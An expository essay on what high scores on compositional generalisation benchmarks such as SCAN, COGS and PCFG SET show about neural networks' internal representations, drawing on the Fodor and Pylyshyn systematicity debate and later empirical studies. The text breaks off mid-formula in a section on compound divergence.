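# What success on compositional generalisation benchmarks shows about a network's internal representations

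## What do these benchmarks test, and what are the two explanations of a high score?

Compositional generalisation means correctly handling new combinations of parts seen in training. For example, someone who learns a made-up verb, "to dax", can immediately follow the instruction "dax twice" because she knows what "twice" does to other verbs. Over the past decade, researchers have built benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, to test whether neural networks can do this too. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. It learns by adjusting the strengths of the connections over many examples, without anyone writing a grammar into it.

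Some networks now score very well on these benchmarks, and there are two possible explanations. A network may have reusable representations of the parts and general operations that combine them, or it may have learned which kinds of task and answer are common and fill in familiar patterns. A high score is consistent with both. Unusual commands can help distinguish them, because a network that relies on familiar patterns should struggle with commands that a network with a general rule for "twice" should handle.

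### SCAN and its splits

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2018) introduced SCAN, the best known of these benchmarks. SCAN is a miniature language of navigation commands with 13 words: "walk", "look", "run", "jump", "turn", "left", "right", "opposite", "around", "twice", "thrice", "and" and "after". The network receives a command and has to produce its one correct translation, a sequence made up of the actions WALK, LOOK, RUN, JUMP, LTURN (turn left) and RTURN (turn right).

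A short set of rules determines every translation. If ⟦x⟧ is the sequence of actions that a phrase x stands for, then ⟦x twice⟧ is ⟦x⟧⟦x⟧, ⟦x and y⟧ is ⟦x⟧⟦y⟧, and ⟦x after y⟧ is ⟦y⟧⟦x⟧. "Jump left" means a left turn and then a jump, "jump opposite left" means two left turns and then a jump, and "jump around left" means a left turn and then a jump, repeated four times. In the command "jump opposite left after walk around left", the word "after" reverses the two halves, so "walk around left" comes first and gives LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK. "Jump opposite left" then adds LTURN LTURN JUMP.

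The grammar generates a finite number of commands. There are 34 phrases without repetition or conjunction, from "run" to "turn around right". Each can stand alone or be followed by "twice" or "thrice", which makes 102 phrases. A command is either one of these 102 phrases or any two of them joined by "and" or "after", so the total is 102 + 2 × 102², or 20,910.

A held-out split turns this list of commands into a test of generalisation by keeping chosen combinations out of training and saving them for the test. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) gives a formal definition. A compositional type is a pair (**p**, r), where **p** is a group of basic parts, called primitives, and r is the rule that combines them. The training types and the test types must not overlap, C_train ∩ C_test = ∅, but training must include every primitive and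 every rule that the test needs. For instance, a network trained on "jump twice after run" and "run and turn left" might be tested on "jump twice and turn left". The definition concerns only the data and places no condition on what happens inside a network that passes.

### What the recurrent networks of 2018 could do

Lake and Baroni tested sequence-to-sequence networks, which turn one string of symbols into another. An encoder takes in the command word by word and builds up a vector (a list of numbers), and a decoder produces actions from that vector one at a time. The network's hidden activity is the set of values its units take between input and output. The networks were recurrent, meaning that they carry a running state from each word to the next. Much of the later research uses transformers, which replace the running state with attention, a learned mechanism for drawing information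 from any position in the sequence.

The search was thorough for its time, covering 180 network designs, with five runs of nearly every design and 100,000 training presentations per run. The table gives the accuracy of the best design for each split and of the design that did best overall, a two-layer LSTM, which is a type of network whose gates control how much it retains from step to step.

| Split | In training | In the test | Best for this split | Best overall |
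|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% of all commands | The other 20% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Length | 16,990 commands that need up to 22 actions | 3,920 commands that need 24 to 48 | 20.8% | 13.8% |
| Add "turn left" | "Turn left" on its own, plus all commands for other actions | Longer commands with "turn left" | 90.3% | 90.0% |
| Add "jump" | "Jump" on its own, plus all commands for other actions | Longer commands with "jump" | 1.2% | 0.08% |

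The near-perfect score on the random split did not depend on a large training set. When Lake and Baroni trained on only 4% of the commands, the best overall design still got about 93% of new commands right. It got about 54% right when trained on 2%, and about 5% when trained on 1% (some 210 commands). But the test commands were not very new, because nearly all of them pair phrases from the same stock of 102. Even the 2% sample contained every such phrase needed for the test, each appearing eight times on average. A program that stored the translation of each of the 102 phrases and could join two translations in the right order would score 100% on the random split without any representation of "jump" or "twice".

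The length split is harder to pass that way, and the networks mostly failed it. Their few successes were at the short end of the test range, with a sharp drop between 25 and 26 actions, and came only on commands of eight or nine words, the same command lengths that were paired with the longest action sequences in training. Lake and Baroni checked whether the decoder was stopping too early by forcing it to continue to the correct length. Accuracy rose from 13.8% to 23.6% for the best overall design and from 20.8% to 60.2% for the best design for this split, so early stopping explained only part of the failure.

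The add-jump split is the closest to the "dax" example. "Jump" on its own made up about a tenth of all training presentations, so the networks had learned the word well. Their training also included "run twice", "walk twice" and "look twice". Yet they failed on "jump twice", and in a typical run the best overall design got only two composed "jump" commands right, both of which began with a plain jump.

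The network probably did well on "turn left" under the same procedure because the action LTURN appears throughout the training outputs. Commands such as "walk left" and "jump around left" produce it, so the training data showed how the action behaves in longer sequences, even though the words "turn left" appeared only in isolation. In the "jump" test, the action JUMP occurred in training only with the bare command. In the typical "turn left" run that Lake and Baroni examined, all 45 errors were on conjunctions in which one half was "turn left" or "turn left thrice". The network translated "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left". A person who understands "turn left" would be unlikely to make that pattern of mistakes.

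Lake and Baroni then added a few composed "jump" commands to the training data, in case the network had lacked evidence that "jump" is the same sort of word as "walk". The network got 38.3% of the remaining composed commands right when trained with 8 of them, 77.8% with 16, and 88.4% with 32. It did generalise substantially, but its accuracy rose gradually, whereas a learner that had worked out the rule for "twice" would need to discover only once that "jump" is a verb.

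They also looked briefly inside the network, comparing the encoder's vectors for different commands by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. "Run" was close to "look" (0.73) and "walk" (0.65), but the nearest neighbour of "jump" was "run", at 0.15. So the failure had a counterpart in the hidden activity, where the vector for "jump" was unlike those for the other verbs.

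The add-jump test is arguably unfair, because a learner that has seen "jump" thousands of times, but never in a longer command, might reasonably conclude that the word does not combine with others. Baroni (2019), in *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks*, accepts this objection and discusses a split designed to avoid it. The training data for that split include many examples of "left" and "right" working alike, and omit only the combination of "around" with "right". Recurrent networks did worse on this split than on "jump" (2.5% against 12.5% for carefully tuned models), so the objection does not explain their failure to generalise here.

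Researchers have since found ways to raise SCAN scores, some of them surprisingly simple. Lake and Baroni later got far better results by training a network on many small artificial languages, a method they call meta-learning for compositionality (MLC). The natural interpretation of near-zero scores was that the networks had no general rules, but scores near 100% have no such obvious interpretation. An argument thirty years older than SCAN helps explain why.

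### Why the argument was about representations

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks, could not be right as a theory of thinking. They began with language. Someone who learned English by memorising an enormous phrase book could learn any page without the others, so she might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. No real speaker of English can say that John loves the girl without also being able to say that the girl loves John.

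This property is called systematicity. A systematic mind that can handle "John loves Mary" can also handle "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn held that both language and thought are systematic, and that many animals have this property too. An animal would be very strange if it could learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle, but could never learn to pick the one where the triangle is larger. They called a mind with such gaps "punctate", and thought it was no accident that no such minds exist.

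If the ability to think one thought always comes with the ability to think the other, the two mental representations are probably made of the same parts, since that would best explain the connection. Fodor and Pylyshyn drew two requirements from this. First, complex representations must have parts that are themselves representations, and the meaning of the whole must depend on the meanings of the parts and their arrangement. Second, mental processes must respond to that arrangement. For example, a process that goes from "P and Q" to "P" must apply to anything of that form, however complicated P and Q are.

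Each part must also keep roughly the same meaning from one sentence to another. If "John" didn't contribute roughly the same thing to "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John", understanding one sentence wouldn't help with the other. Idioms are an exception, since knowing the words "kick" and "bucket" doesn't help a learner of English understand "kick the bucket".

Fodor and Pylyshyn insisted that the physical counterparts of the symbols, and their structure, must cause the behaviour. Structure that exists only in a diagram's labels is not enough. A diagram of a network might label one node "A&B" and a connected node "A". The first label contains the second, but the first node does not contain the second node, and the network would run in exactly the same way with different labels. A device that did contain structured expressions would still fail Fodor and Pylyshyn's second requirement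 if its operation did not depend on that structure.

A connectionist could reply that networks can be made systematic by building only those that have a node for "b loves a" whenever they have a node for "a loves b". Fodor and Pylyshyn agreed that this was possible, but answered that it stipulates systematicity without explaining it, since some mechanism would have to make the nodes come in pairs. A good set of outputs could therefore not settle the matter for them, because they granted from the start that a network might give all the right answers.

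They also thought a network could implement a symbolic system, much as a computer's circuits implement a program, and they had "no objection at all to networks as potential implementation models". But they rejected the idea that networks offer an alternative to symbols at the level of thought. McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, sets out the resulting dilemma. Either connectionism cannot explain the systematicity of thought, in which case it is inadequate as a theory of the mind's architecture, or it explains systematicity by implementing a language of thought, in which case it is not an alternative to one.

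Connectionists disputed both halves of the argument. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that it assumes networks lack structured representations, when many connectionists had tried to build them in. Other models followed as answers to the challenge, but according to *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), it was generally unclear whether they met it.

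The implementation question has different consequences for interpreting benchmark scores than for the debate about human minds. If someone found constituents and structure-sensitive operations inside a successful network, Fodor and Pylyshyn would win their argument against connectionism as a rival theory of mind. For benchmarks, the same finding would confirm that the network owes its score to compositional representations. We can therefore use the debate's central distinction, between producing the right outputs and producing them by using compositional representations, without settling the dispute about human minds.

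### Four sentences

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate the distinction with a very small language. It has two names, a and b, one relation, R, and four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. If R means "loves", aRa means that a loves itself and aRb means that a loves b.

Two different systems can master a language whose only sentences are aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. One is a lookup table with four entries, each pairing a whole sentence with its meaning. The other has the meanings of the names a and b and of R, along with the rule that any name, followed by R, followed by any name, is a sentence. Both answer every question in this language correctly, so no benchmark confined to the four sentences could distinguish them.

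If speakers store the four sentences in a table, the entries are independent, so a speaker could have any of 15 non-empty collections, including one that contains aRb but not bRa. If speakers use the rule, only three collections are possible. A speaker who knows only the name a has aRa, a speaker who knows only b has bRb, and a speaker who knows both has all four sentences. If every speaker has all four, the rule explains why, whereas with a table it would be a coincidence repeated in each new speaker.

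Goodale and Mascarenhas add that a table may well be the most efficient way to build such a small system. Their point is about explanation and does not imply that tables are bad engineering. They also acknowledge that a symbolic grammar can have an arbitrary gap, such as a rule that only *a* may come first. Such a grammar is more complicated than one without the gap, and somebody would have to justify the complication. Symbolic systems are therefore systematic by default, but they don't have to be.

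Behaviour can sometimes distinguish a table from a rule. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) discusses a larger case from the philosopher Gareth Evans, a language with 10 names and 10 predicates that form 100 sentences. A speaker might know 100 separate facts, one per sentence, or 20 facts about words and a way to combine them. The two speakers behave alike on those 100 sentences. Evans proposed teaching each of them one sentence, Fz, with a new name, z, and then testing whether they understand Gz and Hz. In the four-sentence language, the same experiment would introduce a third name, c, in the sentence cRa. The speaker with the rule would then understand aRc, bRc, cRb and cRc without further teaching, while the speaker with the table would have to learn each one separately.

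This is, in effect, the add-jump split. The logic behind the benchmark is sound, because success on a new combination rules out a bare table of whole commands. It doesn't rule out the mechanisms between such a table and a general rule, and a network with thousands or millions of adjustable connections could implement many of them.

### Behaviour as evidence

In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) distinguish behavioural systematicity, which is systematicity in a model's outputs, from representational systematicity, which comes from internal representations built of reusable parts. They criticise many papers for invoking Fodor and Pylyshyn, who argued about representations, and then reporting only behaviour.

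A high score can be misread, as happened in animal psychology. In one classic task, an animal sees two identical shapes and has to choose, from two other pairs, the pair that shows the same relation. Researchers took success as a sign that the animal could reason about sameness. Later experiments showed that certain animals solved the task by responding to how much variety there was in a set of items, without grasping any relation, which researchers could not have discovered from the original scores alone.

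How much we can learn from a score therefore depends on what the test requires. Vegner and colleagues judge this with a scale that Robert Hadley proposed in 1994. A weakly systematic system can handle new sentences in which every word is in a grammatical position it also had in training. A quasi-systematic system can also do this when the sentences contain embedded clauses. A strongly systematic system can handle words in grammatical positions they never had in training. Vegner and colleagues suspect that SCAN's random split requires only weak systematicity. The length split requires at least quasi-systematicity, and the add-jump split is meant to test strong systematicity, though without embedded clauses. Scores of 99.8% on the random split and 1.2% on the add-jump split are what we would expect from networks that are only weakly systematic.

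If a network can pass a test by weaker means than the test is meant to detect, a high score is not evidence for or against systematic representations. Fodor and Pylyshyn would infer from a high score on a valid test that the network has systematic representations, but Vegner and colleagues think that only examining the network's internals can prove it. They point out that a network that behaved systematically on a valid test but demonstrably lacked systematic representations would overcome the 1988 challenge outright.

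Failure is ambiguous too. A network may fail a valid test because it has no systematic representations, or because a later stage of its computation does not use the ones it has. So the low scores of 2018 do not prove that recurrent networks had no reusable codes for words, although the isolated position of "jump" among the encoder's vectors does suggest that this word lacked one.

### The two explanations

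According to the representation explanation, a network scores highly because it has compositional representations and operations that apply to them. A compositional representation is an internal code that has a component for each part of what it represents. Each component keeps its meaning across contexts and can be read or changed separately.

A component for "jump" is reusable only if it is the same in "jump twice", in "walk after jump" and in commands the network has never seen. Fodor and Pylyshyn discuss a scheme without reusable components, which represents the thought that John loves the girl by a set of features, one for "John as the lover" and another for "the girl as the beloved". If "John as the lover" and "John as the beloved" are unrelated features, a mind could have either without the other, so the scheme doesn't explain systematicity. Similarly, a network might have one code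 for "jump" before "twice" and a different one for "jump" after "and", and still get both commands right.

A component is addressable if it can be read and replaced on its own. Reading it requires a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a given property in hidden activity. The probe should detect "jump" in commands it was not trained on. To test replacement, we can take the hidden activity for "jump twice after walk" and replace the component for "jump" with the one for "run", leaving everything else unchanged. The output should change from WALK JUMP JUMP to WALK RUN RUN. If the network produces nonsense or changes only one of the two jumps, "jump" did not have its own addressable component.

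The computation also has to use the component. Vegner and colleagues stress that a probe can succeed even when the network does not use what the probe finds. They cite an experiment in which a transformer learned a task built from recombinable hidden variables. The researchers could recover those variables from the network's activity, but the network failed on unfamiliar combinations because it did not use the variables to compute its answers. A causal intervention can test for this kind of use. Researchers change the hidden activity and check whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts, as in the swap of "jump" for "run".

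On the task-distribution explanation, a network scores highly because it has learned which tasks, patterns and outputs are likely, without learning general rules. This is different from memorisation, because the test commands are new on either explanation, and such a network can generalise a long way by relying on how new commands resemble those it was trained on. It has learned which phrases go together, how long answers tend to be, and what shape of answer tends to follow a given word, and it uses these patterns to produce the output that best fits a new command.

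The two explanations predict different errors. If the network applies a rule for "twice", it should do equally well with "run", "walk" and "jump", since all three play the same role in the rule. It may still make mistakes, but these should depend on which rules a command requires or increase with the length of the task. For example, a network that lacks a rule for "thrice" should get every "thrice" command wrong. A network that relies on resemblance should do worse as commands become less like the training data, and may well succeed with one verb but fail with another.

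The two explanations also predict different patterns of learning. Lake and Baroni expected "all-or-nothing" behaviour from a system with rules, which should handle every composed "jump" command once it knows that "jump" is a verb. On the task-distribution explanation, each further example helps with similar commands, so accuracy rises gradually. The results seem to fit this explanation better. Accuracy rose from 38.3% to 88.4% as the number of composed "jump" commands in training increased from 8 to 32. The network was also taught "turn left" and "jump" in the same way, but its accuracy was 90% for "turn left" and almost zero for "jump", depending on how often each action had appeared in training outputs.

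Finally, the two explanations make different predictions about what happens when a language's rules stay fixed and only what is common in it changes, with longer commands, rarer pairings or different output lengths. If the representation explanation is right, accuracy should hold, within the limits of the network's capacity. If the task-distribution explanation is right, accuracy should fall, and fall most where the new test differs most from the old frequencies. An ordinary benchmark cannot show which happens if its test questions come from the same procedure as its training data. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) builds its method around this problem, treating accuracy on such questions as one level of evidence and the transfer of a demonstrated rule under a controlled change of structure as a higher one.

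### A range with two ends

Most real networks probably fall somewhere between the two explanations. The representation explanation requires both codes for the parts and operations over them, and a network may have the codes without the operations. For example, it might represent "jump" with the same vector wherever the word appears, yet handle "twice" with a mix of special-case methods that work for some phrases and not for others. Fodor and Pylyshyn recognised this possibility, remarking that a theorist who accepts structured representations but has only association to work on them is in the position of "having the can but not the opener".

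Baroni describes a convolutional network, a design without recurrence, that scored 100% on SCAN's random split, 69.2% on "jump" and 56.7% on "around right". Guessing would score almost zero, so the network had learned something important. Its errors were spread fairly evenly over the constructions, which counted against the first explanation he and Roberto Dessì considered, that it had learned some of the rules and missed others, perhaps "twice" but not "thrice". It could, for example, carry out "jump left after walk" but not "jump left after run". What it had learned about "jump" worked for most commands but was not a set of rules. Its outputs alone cannot show whether it had a reusable code for the word.

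Generality also comes in degrees. A network could apply an operation correctly to every verb, but only within the range of lengths found in its training data. One could call this a rule with a limited range or a well-learned pattern, and the choice is partly a matter of wording. It is more useful to state which changes to the input the network can handle.

*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that people are also imperfect at rule-like generalisation, that they use heuristics which depart from the symbolic ideal, and that networks trained by meta-learning capture the variety of human answers better than purely symbolic models do. If people are the standard, scattered errors do not disqualify a network. Goodale and Mascarenhas answer that a person may have a systematic ability and still slip in a particular case, because of distraction or an unfortunate association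 with a name, and that Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge was never about imitating human performance. Both points seem right, but the first concerns how closely a network resembles people, while the second concerns whether its correct answers come from reusable parts. A network could make human-looking mistakes with or without such parts.

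## Can a network pass a held-out test without compositional representations?

A network that passes a held-out test can't be relying on a table of whole commands, but it may still lack a general rule for a word such as "twice". Researchers have found several ways to raise SCAN scores without such rules. The simplest needs no change to the network, because some tests contain very little that is new.

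### Repetition between training and test

SCAN's random split is the clearest case. Lake and Baroni give "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice" as an example of a new test command, but each half appears 83 times in training beside the word "after". In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) reduced each command to a pattern by treating all verbs as the same, and doing likewise for the words within interchangeable pairs such as "left" and "right". Even with only 40% of SCAN's commands in training, every pattern in a random test set also appeared in training.

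Repeating the test's phrases in the training set makes a high score possible but does not guarantee one. When Lake and Baroni trained a network on only 1% of the commands, the training set lacked just one of the short phrases the test required, and the others appeared about four times each. A lookup table of phrases would have been enough for nearly every test command, but the network almost always failed. It needed far more repetition than a table would before it could recombine phrases at all.

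### Networks that only need a pointer

In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) noticed that producing SCAN's answers requires very little memory. A decoder can move a pointer through the command, translate each phrase as it comes, and handle "thrice" by counting, without checking which actions it has already produced. To test this, they removed the connections that feed a decoder's last action back into it, but kept its running state and its attention to the command. They compared these reduced networks with complete ones on SCAN and on a new dataset, NACS, which reverses the task so that the network receives a sequence of actions and has to produce a command for it.

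NACS does require memory. For example, LTURN LTURN LTURN LTURN can be "turn around left" or "turn opposite left twice", and either counts as correct. To decide whether to add "twice", the network has to keep track of whether it has just written "around" or "opposite". The table gives results for GRUs (gated recurrent networks similar to LSTMs) with attention.

| Network | SCAN, random | NACS, random | SCAN, "turn left" | NACS, "turn left" |
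|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 99.8% | 59.1% | 55.9% |
| Reduced | 100% | 51.2% | 90.8% | 16.9% |

The two networks perform similarly on SCAN's random split, but the reduced network does clearly better on the "turn left" split. Bastings and colleagues conclude that a perfect SCAN score does not imply strong generalisation, because a network can get one by translating word by word.

The reduced network fails on NACS partly because its design leaves out information that the task requires. A word-by-word translator also has some compositional structure, since it must have a translation of "jump" that it can use anywhere in a command. But it doesn't need a general operation for "twice", because SCAN's phrases are short and counting is enough.

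The same experiments complicate the argument from speed of learning, because a steep rise on SCAN may mean only that a network has learned to translate "jump" in the middle of a command. Lake and Baroni's network improved only gradually as they added composed "jump" commands, but the reduced GRU reached 70.9% after a single such command and 99.0% after eight. On NACS, the complete GRU reached only 21.9% after eight.

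### Supplying the missing contexts

A designer can also change the training data. Auersperger and Pecina (2021), in *Solving SCAN Tasks with Data Augmentation and Input Embeddings*, added invented words to SCAN. For the "jump" test, these were verbs ("action1", "action2" and so on), each with its own output action. For the tests on "right", they were directions, such as "dir1". The added data never contained the held-out combinations. The table shows the average results for an ordinary LSTM with attention over 25 runs.

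| Held-out combination | Original training data | With 100 invented words |
|---|---|---|
| "Jump" in longer commands | 0.1% | 57.9% |
| A verb directly followed by "right" | 3.2% | 99.9% |
| "Opposite right" | 0.04% | 99.97% |
| "Around right" | 0.0% | 98.7% |

With a small change to the attention mechanism and some noise in training, accuracy rose to 98.9% on "jump" and 99.8% on "around right".

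Auersperger and Pecina argue that this could count as a success for compositional learning. A network that has seen "around" with dozens of directions has good evidence that any direction can follow it, and it still has to extend what it has learned to "around right". But they doubt that their networks use much compositionality. They suspect that a network only needs to attend to the relevant word and replace it with its counterpart, such as "right" with RTURN or "jump" with JUMP.

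To check, they held out every command containing "around left twice" or "around right twice". Neither "around" nor "twice" has a counterpart among the actions, so the network has to combine two operations. The ordinary LSTM scored 10.1%, the modified network 8.8%, and the modified network with 100 invented directions 5.5%. Answer length can't explain these failures, because "jump around left twice" requires 16 actions and the training data included "jump around left thrice", which requires 24. The designs that had nearly solved the "around right" test evidently had no rule for "twice" they could apply to an "around" phrase.

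Some augmentation methods supply the missing contexts more directly. Auersperger and Pecina describe an earlier method, GECA, that put 5% of the "jump" test and 1% of the "around right" test into the training data, and raised accuracy to 87% and 82%. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) reports that dividing the training data into recurring patterns before training also improved both scores. With the data already divided, the network did not have to find the boundaries between the parts itself.

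The design of the network can encourage the same strategy of finding a word and translating it. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) describes a network in which one stream of information determines which word of the command the network looks at, and another supplies that word's meaning. In Auersperger and Pecina's comparison, this design had a median accuracy of 91.0% on "jump" but 28.9% on "around right". The standard deviations over 25 runs were 27.4 and 34.8 percentage points, so a network's random starting values could determine whether it passed.

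### Symmetry built in by the designer

The most direct way to give a network the missing knowledge is to build it in. Gordon, Lopez-Paz and colleagues (2020) did this with equivariant networks in *Permutation Equivariant Models for Compositional Generalization in Language*. A network f is equivariant to a change g if f(gx) = g f(x) for every input x, which means that changing the input before running the network gives the same result as changing the output afterwards. For the "jump" test, g swaps "jump" with "run" in the command and JUMP with RUN in the answer. If an equivariant network translates "run twice" as RUN RUN, it must translate "jump twice" as JUMP JUMP.

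Basu, Sattigeri and colleagues (2022), in *Equi-Tuning*, showed that one can add this symmetry to a network after training. If M is the original network, the new one computes

M_G(x) = ½ [M(x) + g⁻¹M(gx)].

Given "jump twice", the converted network runs M on both "jump twice" and "run twice", swaps the verbs back in the second result, and averages the two. The original LSTM had failed on "jump twice" but could handle "run twice", so the second result moves the average closer to the right answer. After 10,000 further training steps, accuracy on "jump" had risen from 0.0% to 97.9%. An LSTM with the symmetry built in from the start reached 98.3%. On "around right", where g swaps "left" with "right", the ordinary LSTM scored 0.4%, the converted one 95.7% and the one with built-in symmetry 89.6%.

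These networks behave systematically with the words the designer chose. But in this test a network is supposed to work out for itself that "jump" is the same kind of word as "run", and here the designer supplied that information, choosing a different pair of words for each test. The symmetry between "jump" and "run" would not help with a new verb such as "dax". Fodor and Pylyshyn made a similar complaint about networks in which someone had simply arranged for the right nodes to come in pairs.

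Built-in structure limits what we can infer from the score, though it is not a defect in itself, since human minds may have much of it. Basu and colleagues treated the original network as a black box and applied the symmetry only to its inputs and outputs. The equation guarantees that "jump twice" and "run twice" receive matching answers, but it does not require the network's representation of "jump" to be the same in "jump twice" as in "jump left".

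### Errors that follow no rule

Dessì and Baroni (2019), in *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs*, trained convolutional networks on SCAN without adding invented words or symmetries. These networks process their input through a window that covers several neighbouring words at once. They did far better than recurrent networks on the "jump" and "around right" tests, but their errors were not what we would expect if they had learned some rules and missed others.

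Dessì and Baroni measured the share of wrong answers among the commands containing each word, and found it fairly stable from word to word. They also often found pairs of commands that differed in only one verb, where the network got one right and the other wrong. For example, it translated "run around right" correctly but stopped too early on "walk around right".

An average cannot show this, and can even rank networks misleadingly. A network that had learned every rule of SCAN except the one for "thrice" would score 44.5% on the "jump" test, because 3,429 of the test's 7,706 commands do not contain "thrice". The convolutional networks averaged 69.2% without any sign of a complete rule. Determining which network was closer to having general rules would require looking at the errors.

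Networks whose decoder had a narrow window tended to leave out parts of the answer, such as one of the four turns in "jump around right", while those with a wide window were more likely to produce a wrong action, such as a left turn instead of a right turn. These differences suggest that many errors came from how the networks kept track of a sequence, regardless of which rule the command required. Dessì and Baroni conclude that the networks generalised considerably without anything like rule-based reasoning, and that the line between statistical patterns and symbolic composition may be less clear than people have assumed.

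All of this evidence concerns outputs, but Baroni also describes an experiment by Jacob Andreas that directly examined the code networks used to communicate. One network had to describe objects to another through a limited channel, and the second had to reconstruct the objects from the descriptions. Some training runs produced more compositional codes than others. At least some of the less compositional codes worked as well for new objects as the more compositional ones, so a network can handle new combinations with a code that isn't neatly divided into parts.

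### What a split requires

Networks can pass held-out tests in very different ways, and the tests also differ in how much they require. On Robert Hadley's scale, a network trained on "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim" needs only weak systematicity to understand "Mary loves John", because the training sentences already include Mary as the one who loves and John as the one who is loved. It would need strong systematicity if Mary had always been the one who loves in training and now had to be the one who is loved. Quasi-systematicity, the middle level, adds only embedded clauses to weak systematicity.

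Vegner and colleagues apply the scale to two benchmarks besides SCAN. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) introduced PCFG SET, in which a network applies a series of operations to strings, such as reversing or repeating them. COGS, which Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen published in 2020, requires a network to translate English sentences into logical forms, formulas that specify who did what to whom.

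| Benchmark and split | What is new in the test | Level required |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, random | Pairings of familiar phrases | Weak |
| SCAN, length | Longer answers | At least quasi |
| SCAN, add "jump" | Longer commands with a word seen only alone | Strong, without embedded clauses |
| PCFG SET, systematicity | Pairs of operations never seen together | Weak |
| PCFG SET, productivity | Nine or more operations, after training on up to eight | At least quasi |
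| COGS | Words in new roles, and new sentence structures | Strong |

The systematicity split of PCFG SET is less demanding than its name suggests. Training and test questions have the same limits on length and depth, so each operation has probably appeared in training in most of the positions where the test uses it. COGS is more demanding. For example, its training sentences include "Noah ate the cake on the plate", where "on the plate" modifies the object, and its test sentences include "The cake on the table burned", where "on the table" modifies the subject.

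Hadley's levels describe how test data relate to training data, and a network may reach a level in more than one way. Vegner and colleagues acknowledge this for SCAN, citing Bastings and colleagues as evidence that simple modelling tricks can produce good results on it.

*Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) presents a hand-written program for a variant of COGS, in a language that allows only operations a transformer could carry out. The program uses 19 flat sentence patterns and some general handling of prepositional phrases and clauses, not the recursive, tree-shaped rules that generated the data. But it does have reusable parts, since each pattern treats "the cake" and "Emma" identically, as noun phrases.

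### Failures that come from the notation

COGS also shows how a network can fail for reasons unrelated to meaning. The correct logical form for "Mila liked that the cake was offered to Emma" refers to the cake as x_4, because "cake" is word number 4, counting from zero. Any other unused label would give the formula the same meaning. But a network has to reproduce the whole formula exactly, so it could work out who was offered what and still be marked wrong for writing a different number.

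Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) argued in *ReCOGS* that such details had made COGS look impossible for current models. They kept the meanings the same but removed unnecessary symbols from the formulas, weakened the link between a word's position and its label, and separated the difficulty of longer sentences from that of more deeply nested ones. Vegner and colleagues report that the same models then did much better on new sentence structures. The poor scores on COGS were therefore weak evidence that the models lacked compositional representations. The better scores on ReCOGS don't prove that the models had such representations, because removing an irrelevant obstacle from the notation doesn't show how a network overcomes the remaining ones.

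Dessì and Baroni's networks had a similar problem with SCAN's length split, where they scored almost zero. They used learned codes for each position in a sequence, and these codes did not extend beyond the lengths seen in training, so even a network with a perfect rule for "twice" would have failed.

In other cases, a network has useful information available but uses it poorly. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports an experiment in which a transformer received a library of SCAN's general patterns along with each training command. Its accuracy fell on the splits that hold out particular words and rose only slightly on the length split.

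### Benchmarks that disagree

If these benchmarks all measured one ability, they should rank models in roughly the same order. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (Sun, Williams and Hupkes, 2023) tested this with six kinds of model and 18 splits of four datasets, including SCAN and COGS. For each pair of splits, it computed a rank correlation, Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the two splits rank the models identically, 0 if they agree on as many pairs of models as they disagree on, and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other.

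The average rank correlation between splits was 0.22, which means that two splits ranked about 61% of pairs of models in the same order, where chance would give 50%. Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits reached 0.7, the threshold for high agreement. Repeated training runs on the same split reached only 0.76, so noise explains some, but not most, of the disagreement between splits.

T5 and BART, two transformers pretrained on large amounts of text, scored similarly on COGS (82.9% and 78.6%) but very differently on SCAN's "jump" test (95.0% and 0.4%). Results also differed between splits of the same kind. Sun and colleagues compared the splits that test longer examples in all four datasets and found an average correlation of just 0.16. Splits of the two human-written datasets correlated more strongly with each other (0.54) than splits of artificial datasets did (0.22).

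Disagreement between benchmarks does not show which one is at fault, or whether any is. The researchers trained each model separately on each dataset, so the T5 that learned SCAN was a different network from the T5 that learned COGS, and one could have developed compositional representations while the other did not. Still, the results make it hard to treat a high score on one benchmark as evidence of a general ability. Researchers still rely on these datasets, and *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* used both SCAN and COGS in 2026.

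### Harder splits and compound divergence

Harder splits do rule out specific shortcuts. A network can pass SCAN's random split using stored phrases, but these don't help it with "jump twice". Networks that relied on replacing words with their counterparts failed the "around twice" split. Each new split leaves fewer possible explanations for a high score, even if more than one remains.

Keysers and colleagues developed a general method for making such splits. They distinguish atoms, the basic parts of an example, from compounds, which are combinations of atoms. Suppose the training questions are "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test questions are "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?". Every name, verb and question form is equally common in the two sets, but the test combines each question form with the other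 verb.

To measure the difference between training and test, let p_k be the share of item k in the training data and q_k its share in the test. The similarity of the two distributions is

C_α = Σ_k p_k^α q_k^(1−α),

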